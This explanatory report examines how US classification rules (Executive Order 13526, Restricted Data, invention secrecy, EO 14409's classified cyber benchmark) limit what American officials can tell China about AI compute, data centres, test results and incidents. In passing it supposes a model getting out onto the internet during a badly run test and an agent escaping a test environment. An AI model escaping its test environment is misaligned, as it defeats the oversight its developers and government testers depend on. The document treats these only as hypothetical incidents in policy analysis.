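# Classified defence information about AI and what governments can tell rival states

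## What would rival states tell each other about AI, and where does secrecy come in?

Governments hold a growing amount of information about advanced AI systems, much of it through their armed forces and security agencies. They know something about what the systems can do, where companies train them and what has gone wrong with them. Some of this information would reassure a rival government, or at least keep it from guessing wrong, but secrecy rules limit what officials may share. The main rivals are the United States and China, where most work on the most capable systems takes place.

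Interstate transparency means that one government gives another information about its own activities to reduce fear and miscalculation. It often takes the form of a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice that lowers the risk of conflict through misunderstanding. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes such measures from arms control proper, which sets limits or reductions. Confidence-building measures can leave arsenals unchanged and rely on openness and cooperation alone. Examples in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures* include hotlines between commanders, advance notice of exercises and missile tests, and exchanges of information on the locations of nuclear facilities.

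### Advance notice of a missile test

A long-range missile with a dummy warhead flies much like one with a real warhead, so a country that tests one without warning risks having the test mistaken for an attack. To reduce that risk, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, required each notice to give the planned date, launch area and area of impact.

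The drafters also protected secrets, requiring each side to disclose little more than the other needed to avoid a panic. For a launch from a submarine, the notice had to name only a quarter of the ocean, or a particular sea or bay, which would hardly help the other navy find the submarine. Each side decided how large an impact area to declare. The agreement did not require either side to disclose the missile's design or the purpose of the test.

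China has no such agreement with the United States, but it has sometimes given notice anyway. When it did so before a test in September 2024, a Pentagon spokeswoman called the step a "common sense, confidence-building measure", according to Bloomberg's *US Hails China's Advanced Notice of ICBM Test as Good Thing* (2024). In its next Pacific test, on July 6, 2026, China fired a missile from a submarine into the South Pacific. Australia had about 23 hours' warning, but the United States and Japan had only hours, according to Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026) in *China’s SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification*. In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice, according to Liang (2026) in *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific*. Rodgers and colleagues write that 24 hours is already the minimum under the Hague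 Code of Conduct, a political agreement on missile launches that China has not joined. Liang writes that the code requires notice without fixing the hours, and that its members have only recommended 24. Governments still disagree about how much notice is enough after half a century of practice with missiles.

### Why a government must first obtain the facts about AI

Private companies hold most of the facts a government might tell a rival about AI, because they design the models, rent or build the data centres, run the tests and notice the failures. A navy announcing a missile test, by contrast, already has all the information it is sharing. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes the developers as the world's foremost experts on their own products and advises the US government to work closely with them before it talks to Beijing.

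Outside observation gives governments only some of the information they need about a rival's AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that a data centre with more than 10,000 high-end AI chips usually covers a large site, has its own electrical substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. But satellite images do not show which model the chips are training or how well it performs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that without reporting from developers, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. He proposes requiring developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, with legal protection for employees who speak up.

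Transparency about AI therefore takes two steps. Information a company holds has to reach its own government, and that government has to pass it to the rival. Neither step is needed for information the company publishes, since the rival can read it directly. In defence and security work, company information reaches the government through three main channels.

**Security testing.** Government specialists test a model, sometimes before its release, to find out whether it could help someone attack computer networks or build a weapon. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) does this work. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, can designate a model with advanced cyber capabilities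 a "covered frontier model". Through testing, officials can learn that an unreleased model exists, see its results and closely examine the methods that produced them.

**Contracts for military and intelligence use.** A defence ministry that buys an AI system learns how it performs on military tasks, what hardware it needs and which safeguards the supplier has altered for the customer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites 2024 announcements by Anduril, Microsoft and Lockheed Martin as signs of how much defence contractors and AI companies now work together. The supplier also learns something about the customer's missions, so a description of how the system performed may mix the company's secrets with the military's.

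**Intelligence collection.** Governments use spies, intercepted communications and satellites to gather information that nobody volunteers, mostly about other countries. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list national intelligence among six ways to check whether a state is keeping to an agreement on AI. States have long used it this way, and may be able to do so without the other side's consent. But the researchers also note that it is more adversarial than the alternatives, third parties have trouble confirming the findings, and nobody knows how well it would work. A government might want to use such findings in talks with a rival, for instance to ask about a suspicious building or to warn of a danger in a third country.

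### Six kinds of information

Proposals for how governments could exchange information about AI range from a telephone line to yearly declarations. Most of the information governments would share under these proposals falls into six kinds, and the case for secrecy differs for each.

| Information | Why a rival would want it | What the sender may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in a training run (the process that builds a model) | It gives a rough idea of how capable the new model may be | The figure shows how fast the sender is moving |
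| Location and capacity of data centres | It shows how much AI work the other side could do, and where | The list could guide sabotage or an attack |
| Existence of an unreleased model | It shows whether the other side is further ahead than its public products suggest | Thieves learn that there is something to steal |
| Result of a dangerous-capability test | It shows whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into networks | The result advertises a weapon, or admits a weakness |
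| Method of a test or safeguard | It lets the rival judge whether a reassuring result deserves belief, and improve its own tests | A reader could learn how to get round the safeguard |
| A serious incident | It helps the rival tell an accident from an attack and guard against the same failure | The report exposes a flaw that others could exploit |

The broadest proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence. Barnett, who works there, suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and share updates on AI capabilities that their developers have not made public. He expects this to help prepare for later inspections and to let each side judge whether the other is close to building something catastrophically dangerous.

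Scher and colleagues, from the same institute, sketch a more detailed path towards a treaty in which the two countries would confidentially disclose information every year about their most consequential AI systems. Each disclosure would cover a system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware that runs it, and the location and capacity of the data centres, but not algorithms or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The two governments would also give advance notice of training runs and deployments above an agreed size, which is the closest thing in these proposals to the missile notice of 1988. They call this path a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it as such, but a separate list of steps for today includes sharing the locations of large data centres with other countries that have sizeable AI capabilities.

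Declared figures for computing power would go out of date quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the top of that range, a rival could learn almost nothing about this year's model from last year's figure.

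A list of data centres has a different weakness, because it covers only those that a government chooses to declare. Baker and colleagues therefore split checking into two tasks, confirming that the declared computing does what its owner claims and looking for computing that nobody declared. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times quoted Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, on the suspicion in American AI circles that China's stated focus on practical applications might be cover for a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". The newspaper added that most insiders take Beijing's stated priorities at face value. No declaration would convince somebody who was already suspicious, though a false one would at least have consequences for the government that made it if it came to light.

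Other authors would start smaller, with tests and incidents. Singer wants the two governments to compare how they test models for extreme risks, including how best to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. But he thinks neither side should reveal the prompts it uses to make a model disclose sensitive data, or the specialist knowledge that testers feed into models in fields such as biology. Brookings' *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* proposes regular meetings of technical experts, and warns against turning them into a negotiation in which each side expects something in return for every concession. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, has called for a working group on how each side uses testing and for an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. Kyle Chan, quoted with approval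 in Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, would have the governments share limited information about misuse and safety incidents.

There is some Chinese interest in the same topics. The newsletter aisafetychina reports that one Chinese expert favours a mutual exchange on incident reporting, evaluation methods and red-teaming, provided that the United States does not write the rules alone. That condition reflects the failure of the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024. Participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was US national security adviser during the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal for limits as a trap. Secrecy rules did not cause that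 breakdown, but they become a constraint once both sides want to talk. Both now say they do, having agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### Classified, controlled and cleared

*Classified* information is information a government has formally marked as secret because its release could damage national security. The United States has three levels. Officials mark information Confidential if they expect its release to cause damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage.

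Controlled unclassified information (CUI) sits below these levels. It is not classified, but a US law, regulation or government-wide policy, such as an export-control rule or a privacy law, requires agencies and their contractors to protect it. A document may therefore have no classification marking and still be one that an official cannot email to a foreign embassy.

A *cleared* person is someone the government has approved to see classified information up to a certain level. Even within that level, they may see only the information they need for their job. A cleared contractor is a company the government has approved to hold or use classified information.

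These words describe information and the people who may have it, not the AI model itself, so two accounts of the same model can have different status. Suppose a company discovers that its unreleased model can break into the software that runs power stations. If the company publishes the finding, the Chinese government can read it the same day. If it takes the model to government testers, who try it against secret attack techniques, their report may be classified if it meets conditions set by law. If the company makes the discovery while working on a military contract, it may have accepted limits on what it can say about the work. And if an American agency learns of a similar model in a foreign laboratory from an informant there, even a vague warning to that country's government could endanger the informant.

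Reports from AI developers can inform a government but also restrict what it may tell its rivals. Barnett recommends both that developers report to their governments and that governments share information with rivals. Each recommendation makes sense by itself, but the two are in tension. Companies will say more to officials who promise confidentiality, and Scher and colleagues specifically want AI laboratories' reports to key officials to be non-public. Every such promise adds to what the government knows but cannot freely repeat. Singer's advice to bring the companies into the preparations helps with part of this, because their engineers can point out which details would give away a trade secret, but they cannot release classified information on the government's behalf.

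Inspecting physical sites raises the same difficulty. States that keep AI chips in military data centres may refuse to let anyone count them, Barnett writes, and may keep inspectors away from classified AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors checking the chips do not also see the base. For centres that have to stay secret, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes monitoring devices attached to the chips. The centre could stay cut off from outside networks and release only a short statement, which the rival could verify, that the work inside complied with agreed rules. The statement would not cover chips without the devices, and a government would still have to decide whether to let a rival see it.

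## How does information about a company's AI model become classified?

An American official who wants to share information about an AI model with Beijing must first find out whether that information is classified. Nuclear weapons information has its own statute, but the rules for almost everything else come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009).

The order is still in force. In August 2026 the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, named it as the source of the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (ISOO, 2026). ISOO's list of notices to agencies, which runs into the autumn, includes no replacement. In March ISOO (2026) applied the order to AI tools, forbidding agency staff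 to type classified information into systems that are connected to the internet or not accredited for secrets. But the order contains no special rules for secrets *about* AI, so officials have to fit a finding about a model into categories better suited to weapons, spies and power stations.

### The four conditions

Officials may classify a piece of information only if it meets all four conditions in section 1.1 of the order:

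1. The decision comes from an *original classification authority*. This means the President, the Vice President, an agency head or other official whom the President has designated, or someone who holds the power by written delegation.
2. The government owns the information, controls it or produced it, or somebody else produced it for the government.
3. The information belongs to at least one of eight subject categories.
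4. The official can reasonably expect a leak to damage national security, and is able to identify or describe the damage.

The last condition is loose, because damage includes harm to foreign relations as well as to defence. Under the regulation that implements the order, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 2001—Classified National Security Information* (2010), the official must describe the harm in writing only if somebody later challenges the decision or demands access. The order does require officials to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, but nobody can enforce that requirement in court.

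The eight categories, in section 1.4, are also broad. They cover:

- military plans, weapons and operations
- information from foreign governments
- intelligence activities, sources and methods, and codes
- foreign relations
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security
- programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials
- the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations and infrastructure
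- weapons of mass destruction

Almost anything about a leading AI model could count as a technological matter relating to national security, so the subject test excludes very little. Information about a model that can find flaws in the electricity grid's software also concerns the vulnerabilities of infrastructure, and information about one that can coach somebody through making a pathogen concerns weapons of mass destruction. The requirement that the government own, produce or control the information excludes much more, because most facts about AI models are at first held privately.

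The category for foreign government information covers whatever another government supplies expecting it to be kept confidential, and the order presumes that leaking such information would do damage. If China privately told the United States about an accident at a Chinese laboratory, American officials could classify the account because of how they got it, even if the details were mundane. An exchange meant to make the two countries more open with each other would then create more classified information in the United States.

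### The company's fact and the government's finding

In the earlier example, a company's unreleased model can break into power-station software. Once CAISI has also tested the model, the government has both the company's account of its experiment and a finding of its own. The two have different legal status, though people tend to call both "the test result".

The government's finding easily meets the second condition because government employees produced it. An authorised official could classify it, and probably would if it showed which secret techniques worked.

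The company's finding is harder to classify. The order defines "information" as knowledge that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. This definition excludes what a company learns for itself and does not share. Giving officials a copy does not obviously change that, because *§ 2001.92* (2010) of the Code of Federal Regulations defines control as the power of the agency that originates information to regulate access to it, and an agency that receives a company's report did not originate it.

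The Pentagon's information-security manual, DoD (2012), last changed in January 2025, has a more explicit rule for research that a contractor or individual carries out independently, without access to related classified information. Officials may not classify the results unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them or the developer asks for classification. If the developer refuses to go through security clearance and the government acquires no such interest, the information stays unclassified. The manual does not bind the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but both departments work under the same order. A company that volunteers its own finding should ordinarily remain free to publish it.

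A company can lose the freedom to publish research on its own model in several ways. If it does the work under a government contract, it may be producing the information for the government. It can also sell the government an interest in the research, or request classification itself, perhaps because it fears what thieves would do with the result. The least obvious risk is that its staff learn classified information and use it in their own work. Suppose CAISI's testers tell cleared engineers which secret technique defeated the power-station software, and the engineers build their next experiment around it. The company can no longer present the new result as independent. A developer that expects to publish has good reason to finish and record its own tests before its staff attend a classified briefing.

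The order also requires government contractors, licensees and grantees to protect any information they produce that they believe needs classification, and to send it promptly to the agency with authority over the subject. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. During that time, the company must treat the information as if it were classified.

An agency can certainly classify its own analysts' assessment of a company report, because they wrote it. It is much less clear whether the agency can classify its copy of the report itself while the company goes on discussing the contents in public, and doing so would achieve little.

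The difference between a company's own finding and a classified government finding matters most when a rival asks for confirmation. Suppose the company publishes its result and a Chinese diplomat asks an American counterpart whether it is true. The American may know that it is, but only from the classified government test, so the rival may be unable to learn whether the US government believes the claim. Pentagon staff face a similar problem with leaks, because a leak does not declassify information and the DoD manual forbids them to confirm the accuracy of classified information that has appeared in the press.

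More government testing will produce more of these pairs. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that encourages companies to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before public release, according to Defense One (2026). An earlier version asked for 90 days. The access period gives officials time to produce their own findings about models that their developers have already tested.

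### How secrecy spreads from one document to the next

An official with original authority has to decide only once that a fact is secret. Other people, who need no original authority, then apply the decision through derivative classification, which means marking new material as classified because it restates or builds on already classified information. In the Defense Department, any cleared person who writes such material has to mark it.

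Derivative classifiers, who carry existing classification decisions into new documents, work from existing classified documents or from a security classification guide, which lists the facts about a programme that are classified and at what level. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a guide must describe precisely what needs protection, give a reason and set a date or event at which the secrecy ends. The Federation of American Scientists counted more than two thousand guides in use when President Obama signed his order on classified information, and described them as the system's "detailed operating instructions". The Pentagon's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is a manual on producing them.

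A classification guide might classify any AI model's success rate against a certain class of attack as Secret. A tester who measured a rate of 40 per cent would then mark the figure Secret, without anyone asking whether releasing that figure for that model would harm the country. Whoever wrote the rule may have done so before the model existed.

Classification guides also limit what officials can classify. The DoD manual prohibits staff from classifying by memory or by "general rules" about broad subjects, so an official cannot mark every AI result Secret just because cyber matters are sensitive. If a guide and an older classified document disagree about a fact, the guide takes precedence. A guide can also list facts that are *unclassified*. An agency that expected to talk to China about AI could list the date of a test, or the bare fact that a developer had passed it. Doing this at the start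 would be far easier than extracting the same fact from Secret reports later.

A document takes its overall classification from its most sensitive paragraph, so a summary of ten tests may have Secret printed on every page even if nine of the results are unclassified. The summary stays classified for the longest period that applies to any of its sources. But the order also requires the author to show which portions are classified and which are not, and to put a small amount of secret material in a separate annex whenever practicable.

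Information can stay classified for a long time by the standards of AI. An official who cannot name an earlier date or event for declassification ordinarily sets it for ten years after the decision to classify, and may set it for up to 25. The United States might therefore still be protecting the test score of a 2026 model in 2036. Information that would reveal a human source can stay classified for as long as 75 years. An official can tie declassification to an earlier event if that event is reasonably definite and foreseeable. For example, a finding about a flaw in an unreleased model could be declassified when the developer releases the model or repairs the flaw.

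A company's model can also pick up classified content. If an agency trains a copy on secret intelligence reports, the copy may restate them in new words, which falls within the order's definition of derivative classification. The marking rules in the Code of Federal Regulations cover databases that answer changing queries, though they do not mention generative AI. If such a database cannot work out the right marking for each answer, the answer takes the level of the most sensitive information in the database and carries a warning that nobody may use it as a source for further classification. Applying the same rule to an AI system on a secret network would make even its harmless answers awkward to release, but would not affect the ordinary commercial version of the model.

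### Unclassified facts that become classified together

Officials can classify a *compilation* of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that meets the order's standards and that none of them reveals alone. A government table of American data centres is a good candidate. A local newspaper reports a planning application for one site, an electricity company announces the size of a new connection, and a developer publicises the number of chips. These facts are public, but a table that matched every site with its power supply, chips and military work could show an attacker which few buildings to hit.

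The table would be classified, but the newspaper report would not. A similar table that a company or journalist made from public sources would also fall outside the order, since the government would neither own nor control it. A junior official cannot classify a collection of facts just because it looks dangerous. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the decision has to be based on existing guidance from an original classification authority. If the combination reveals something new, the question has to go to such an authority.

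Compilation is a particular problem for the yearly declarations in Scher and colleagues' treaty path. Such a list brings together scattered facts, which makes it valuable to the other side but also means it could be classified even if every entry were public. A notice about one training run or one site would cause this problem much less often.

### What officials may not classify

Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to use classification to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or hold back information that does not need protection. If an agency set up a test badly and the model got out onto the internet, the agency could not lawfully classify a report on the incident to hide its mistake. It also could not classify one company's excellent safety score to help a competitor.

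But these prohibitions concern the official's purpose, and a single incident report can contain both an embarrassing mistake and a dangerous technical detail. The agency could properly classify the flaw that the model exploited, and the public might not know whether embarrassment also influenced the decision.

The order also protects basic scientific research from classification if it is "not clearly related to the national security". A mathematical paper on why large neural networks learn as well as they do would probably qualify. A paper on training a model to find unknown flaws in software would be less likely to qualify, because it is plainly linked to security and is hardly basic research. Much of what AI companies do falls between the two. For example, a cheaper training method may be a modest piece of engineering but also bring a dangerous capability within reach of more people.

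People with authorised access to information can challenge its marking if they think it is wrong, even if they work outside the agency that applied it. The agency should give a first written response within 60 days, and if it has given none after 120, the challenger can go to an interagency appeals panel. The information stays classified in the meantime. The Information Security Oversight Office reported in August 2026 that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting, over half of them because an agency had missed its deadline. Some of these appeals concern public requests for declassification, which the panel also hears. Still, a company engineer who challenged the classification of a finding about a model could wait so long for a decision that the developer replaces the model first.

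### Nuclear weapons information

None of these four conditions applies to Restricted Data, which Executive Order 13526 leaves to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, or the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Lawyers often call Restricted Data "born secret" because a new fact within the definition is secret without anyone having to decide that it is.

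The definition of Restricted Data does not require the government to own the information, so it appears to cover ideas that private people work out for themselves. The government relied on that reading in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had drawn on public sources and interviews. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows it to treat a private citizen's own deductions as Restricted Data.

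The question matters more in practice with AI models, because a model can combine public sources far faster than a magazine writer. If a model repeats a fact about reactors that the government has declassified, the output is not Restricted Data. If it reproduces weapon details from a leaked document in its training data, the output probably is, since a leak does not declassify information. The hardest case is a model that uses physics textbooks to work out an accurate, still-secret feature of a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of who wrote it, so the output could be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. This application of the Act appears to be untested in court.

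The company might not know that its model had produced classified information. Models also give false answers that sound confident, and an engineer without access to real weapon designs cannot reliably tell a secret from a mistake. Someone with the right clearance has to check, and confirming the answer would itself reveal which part was correct. A developer therefore depends on the government more when testing whether its model can help build a nuclear weapon than when testing its skill at ordinary programming. The detailed results of these weapons-related evaluations are among the least likely to reach a rival state.

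### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gives the government a narrower power over private inventions. When an inventor applies for a patent, the Secretary of Defense and certain other officials can determine that publication would harm national security. The patent office can then order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no property interest in it. According to the DoD manual, which calls the law the Patent Secrecy Act of 1952, the Pentagon marks an application under such an order as classified if the contents warrant it, and as controlled unclassified information if they need less protection.

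The government can therefore use this power to stop a company from disclosing research that doesn't meet the order's second condition. But the power depends on a patent application, and AI developers can keep their training methods as trade secrets instead. Of the facts that governments might want to exchange, such as test scores, incidents and new methods of testing or safeguarding a model, only the new methods look much like patentable inventions.

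### Could Congress make private AI research secret?

Some researchers think the existing system leaves too much in private hands. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a scheme in which government agencies could classify certain kinds of AI research wherever it took place, and people who published it would face penalties like those for publishing other classified information. Alex Mark was writing for the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, an AI safety group, and Aaron Scher is one of the researchers behind the treaty proposal discussed earlier. They worry about algorithmic discoveries that would let reckless or malicious people build dangerous systems, and they compare those discoveries to the nuclear science behind the bomb. A published paper can explain how to build a model even if the model itself is kept secure in a data centre.

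Mark and Scher's historical example predates government secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues voluntarily held back research that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One of the unpublished results indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The episode is good evidence that withholding one paper can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence for a classification law, since the scientists acted without one. Mark and Scher also acknowledge that the basic science of the bomb was already public. Building the weapon took enormous industrial plants, which made the remaining secrets less useful to anyone without such plants. Advanced AI needs expensive data centres too, but the cost of reaching a given level of capability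 falls quickly.

In their view, an executive order could not create such a scheme, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect Congress to authorise an agency clearly before it takes decisions of great economic or political importance. The Atomic Energy Act shows that Congress can write a classification statute for an entire field of science. A statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

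Mark and Scher expect rules that stop researchers from publishing to run into legal trouble. American courts have long protected academic freedom, and they would probably protect company research too, though perhaps less strongly. Such a rule is a "classic prior restraint", meaning that the government suppresses speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. To defend one, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

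A working recipe for a new pathogen might pass that test. A paper showing how to cut training costs by a third would be less likely to pass, because the harm would depend on what many other people did later, and a judge would have to accept a contested forecast about AI to call the harm immediate. *The Progressive* gives the government some support, since a judge did accept the argument about the hydrogen bomb. But that ruling was preliminary, and a bomb is a much more familiar danger than a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend).

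The law on software is less settled than the law on research papers. In the 1990s an academic, Bernstein, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing it. A federal district court agreed with him that software could be protected speech. By Mark and Scher's account, the appeal court declined to extend that protection to object code, the form of a program that a machine reads, because it gives instructions to a computer and does not communicate with people. The case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the government could restrict the release of a finished model more easily than an explanation of how to make it. They also think a licensing scheme for models would stand a better chance in court than the classification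 of research.

The constitutional objection looks even stronger for the facts that rival governments might exchange, because a company's statement that its model failed a safety test, or that an agent escaped from a test environment, is much closer to ordinary factual speech than object code is. Present policy does not point towards compulsion either. According to Defense One, the June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance requirements on AI. The ban covers products, not research papers, and a later President could drop it. But an administration that refuses to require approval for companies' models is unlikely to support a law requiring scientists to get their papers approved.

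### The six kinds of information under the order

The table applies the order's conditions to the six kinds of information that governments might exchange. The likely status of each kind is an inference from the order's wording, and agencies may classify the information differently under their guides for particular programmes.

| Information | Who usually has it first | Category it might meet | Likely status |
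|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in a training run | The developer and its cloud provider | Technological matters relating to national security | The developer's figure is unclassified. An estimate based on spying is probably classified. |
| Location and capacity of data centres | The owner, the electricity supplier and local planners | Vulnerabilities or capabilities of installations | Most single commercial sites are unclassified. Military details and a full national list could be classified. |
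| Existence of an unreleased model | The developer | Technological matters; intelligence sources, if the model is foreign | Unclassified, unless the developer built the model for a secret programme or the government learned of it through spying. |
| Result of a dangerous-capability test | Whoever ran the test | Capabilities of systems; weapons of mass destruction | A company's independent result is unclassified. A government result may be classified, and nuclear details may be Restricted Data. |
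| Method of a test or safeguard | The developer, an outside tester or a government agency | Vulnerabilities of systems; intelligence methods | A company's own method is unclassified. A test built on secret attack techniques, such as the government's classified cyber benchmark, is not. |
| A serious incident | The developer and the victim | Vulnerabilities of infrastructure; intelligence activities | The company's account is usually unclassified. The government's view of who was responsible, and how it knows, may be classified. |

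In most rows, the company holds an unclassified version of the fact. If the developer agreed and no other restriction applied, an American official could give Beijing the developer's training figure or its description of an accident without revealing anything from a classified file. Such a statement would be less useful to China than one backed by the US government's own testing, because a Chinese official might reasonably suspect the company of flattering its product or hiding a fault. The evidence that could confirm or dispel that suspicion is more likely to be classified.

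## What AI test results and rules has the United States kept secret?

When the Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, it wanted most of the centre's work to be unclassified. The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave CAISI the lead on "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. In 2026 the government classified one part of its AI testing and stopped publishing some of the rest.

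An official may need only a superior's agreement to give a rival state an unpublished, unclassified document, if no other restriction applies. If the document is classified, the government must first declassify it or approve it for foreign disclosure, which is the official release of protected information to another government.

### Testing in classified environments

On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements "support testing in classified environments". That wording permits testing in such environments but does not require it, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the testing would take place there. On a secure network, testers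 can use material that they could not bring to an ordinary laboratory, such as secret attack techniques, but testing there does not by itself make a result classified.

CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which show what a model could do for someone who bypassed its protections. Specialists from other agencies could take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, so people outside the Commerce Department also knew about the results.

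The public saw only some of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI did publish evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and on May 1, 2026. Officials in Beijing could therefore read American testers' findings on a leading Chinese model, but presumably not those on an unreleased American one.

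### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

Paragraph (a) requires "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, share this job and must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. CISA may struggle to do its part because the administration has cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

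The paragraph ends by assigning "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult several other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether each model crosses it, but either way an intelligence agency makes the final decision. Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes it to mean that the director decides whether a given model crosses the threshold (Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

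In paragraph (a), "classified" describes the benchmarking process. It is unclear from the paragraph whether every score is also secret, or even the fact that the NSA has designated a model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. Agencies would normally specify exactly what is secret in a security classification guide. They may also share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could allow them to write unclassified summaries.

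The paragraph also covers only cyber capabilities. It does not classify tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or nerve agent, although an official might classify the results under the general rules.

Paragraph (b) deals with the voluntary framework and does not mention classification at all. Under the framework, developers can:

- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model
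- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help the government choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the government may see a model well before the public release that news reports usually mention. The government's access is subject to "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which could stop officials from repeating what a company has told them but do not make the information classified.

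### CAISI stops publishing its assessments

On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the story, one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The instruction came amid worry that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

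Fear of misuse may not have been the only motive. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. This suggests a dispute over who should run the tests. A White House spokeswoman responded with a general statement about the many agencies contributing to the President's AI agenda.

The order did not require this pause. Paragraph (a) would justify holding back a report that revealed the classified cyber benchmark, but it does not cover CAISI's work on chemistry or its comparisons of Chinese and American models. Pausing publication does not classify the reports, so unless an authorised official also classified them, they are unclassified papers that the government has chosen not to release.

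Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on June 26. In a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal American technology, but he argued that open findings help American developers and the people who build benchmarks. He cited CAISI's reports of security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which had warned businesses against using them. The case for withholding those reports is weak, because they concern Chinese models that anyone can download.

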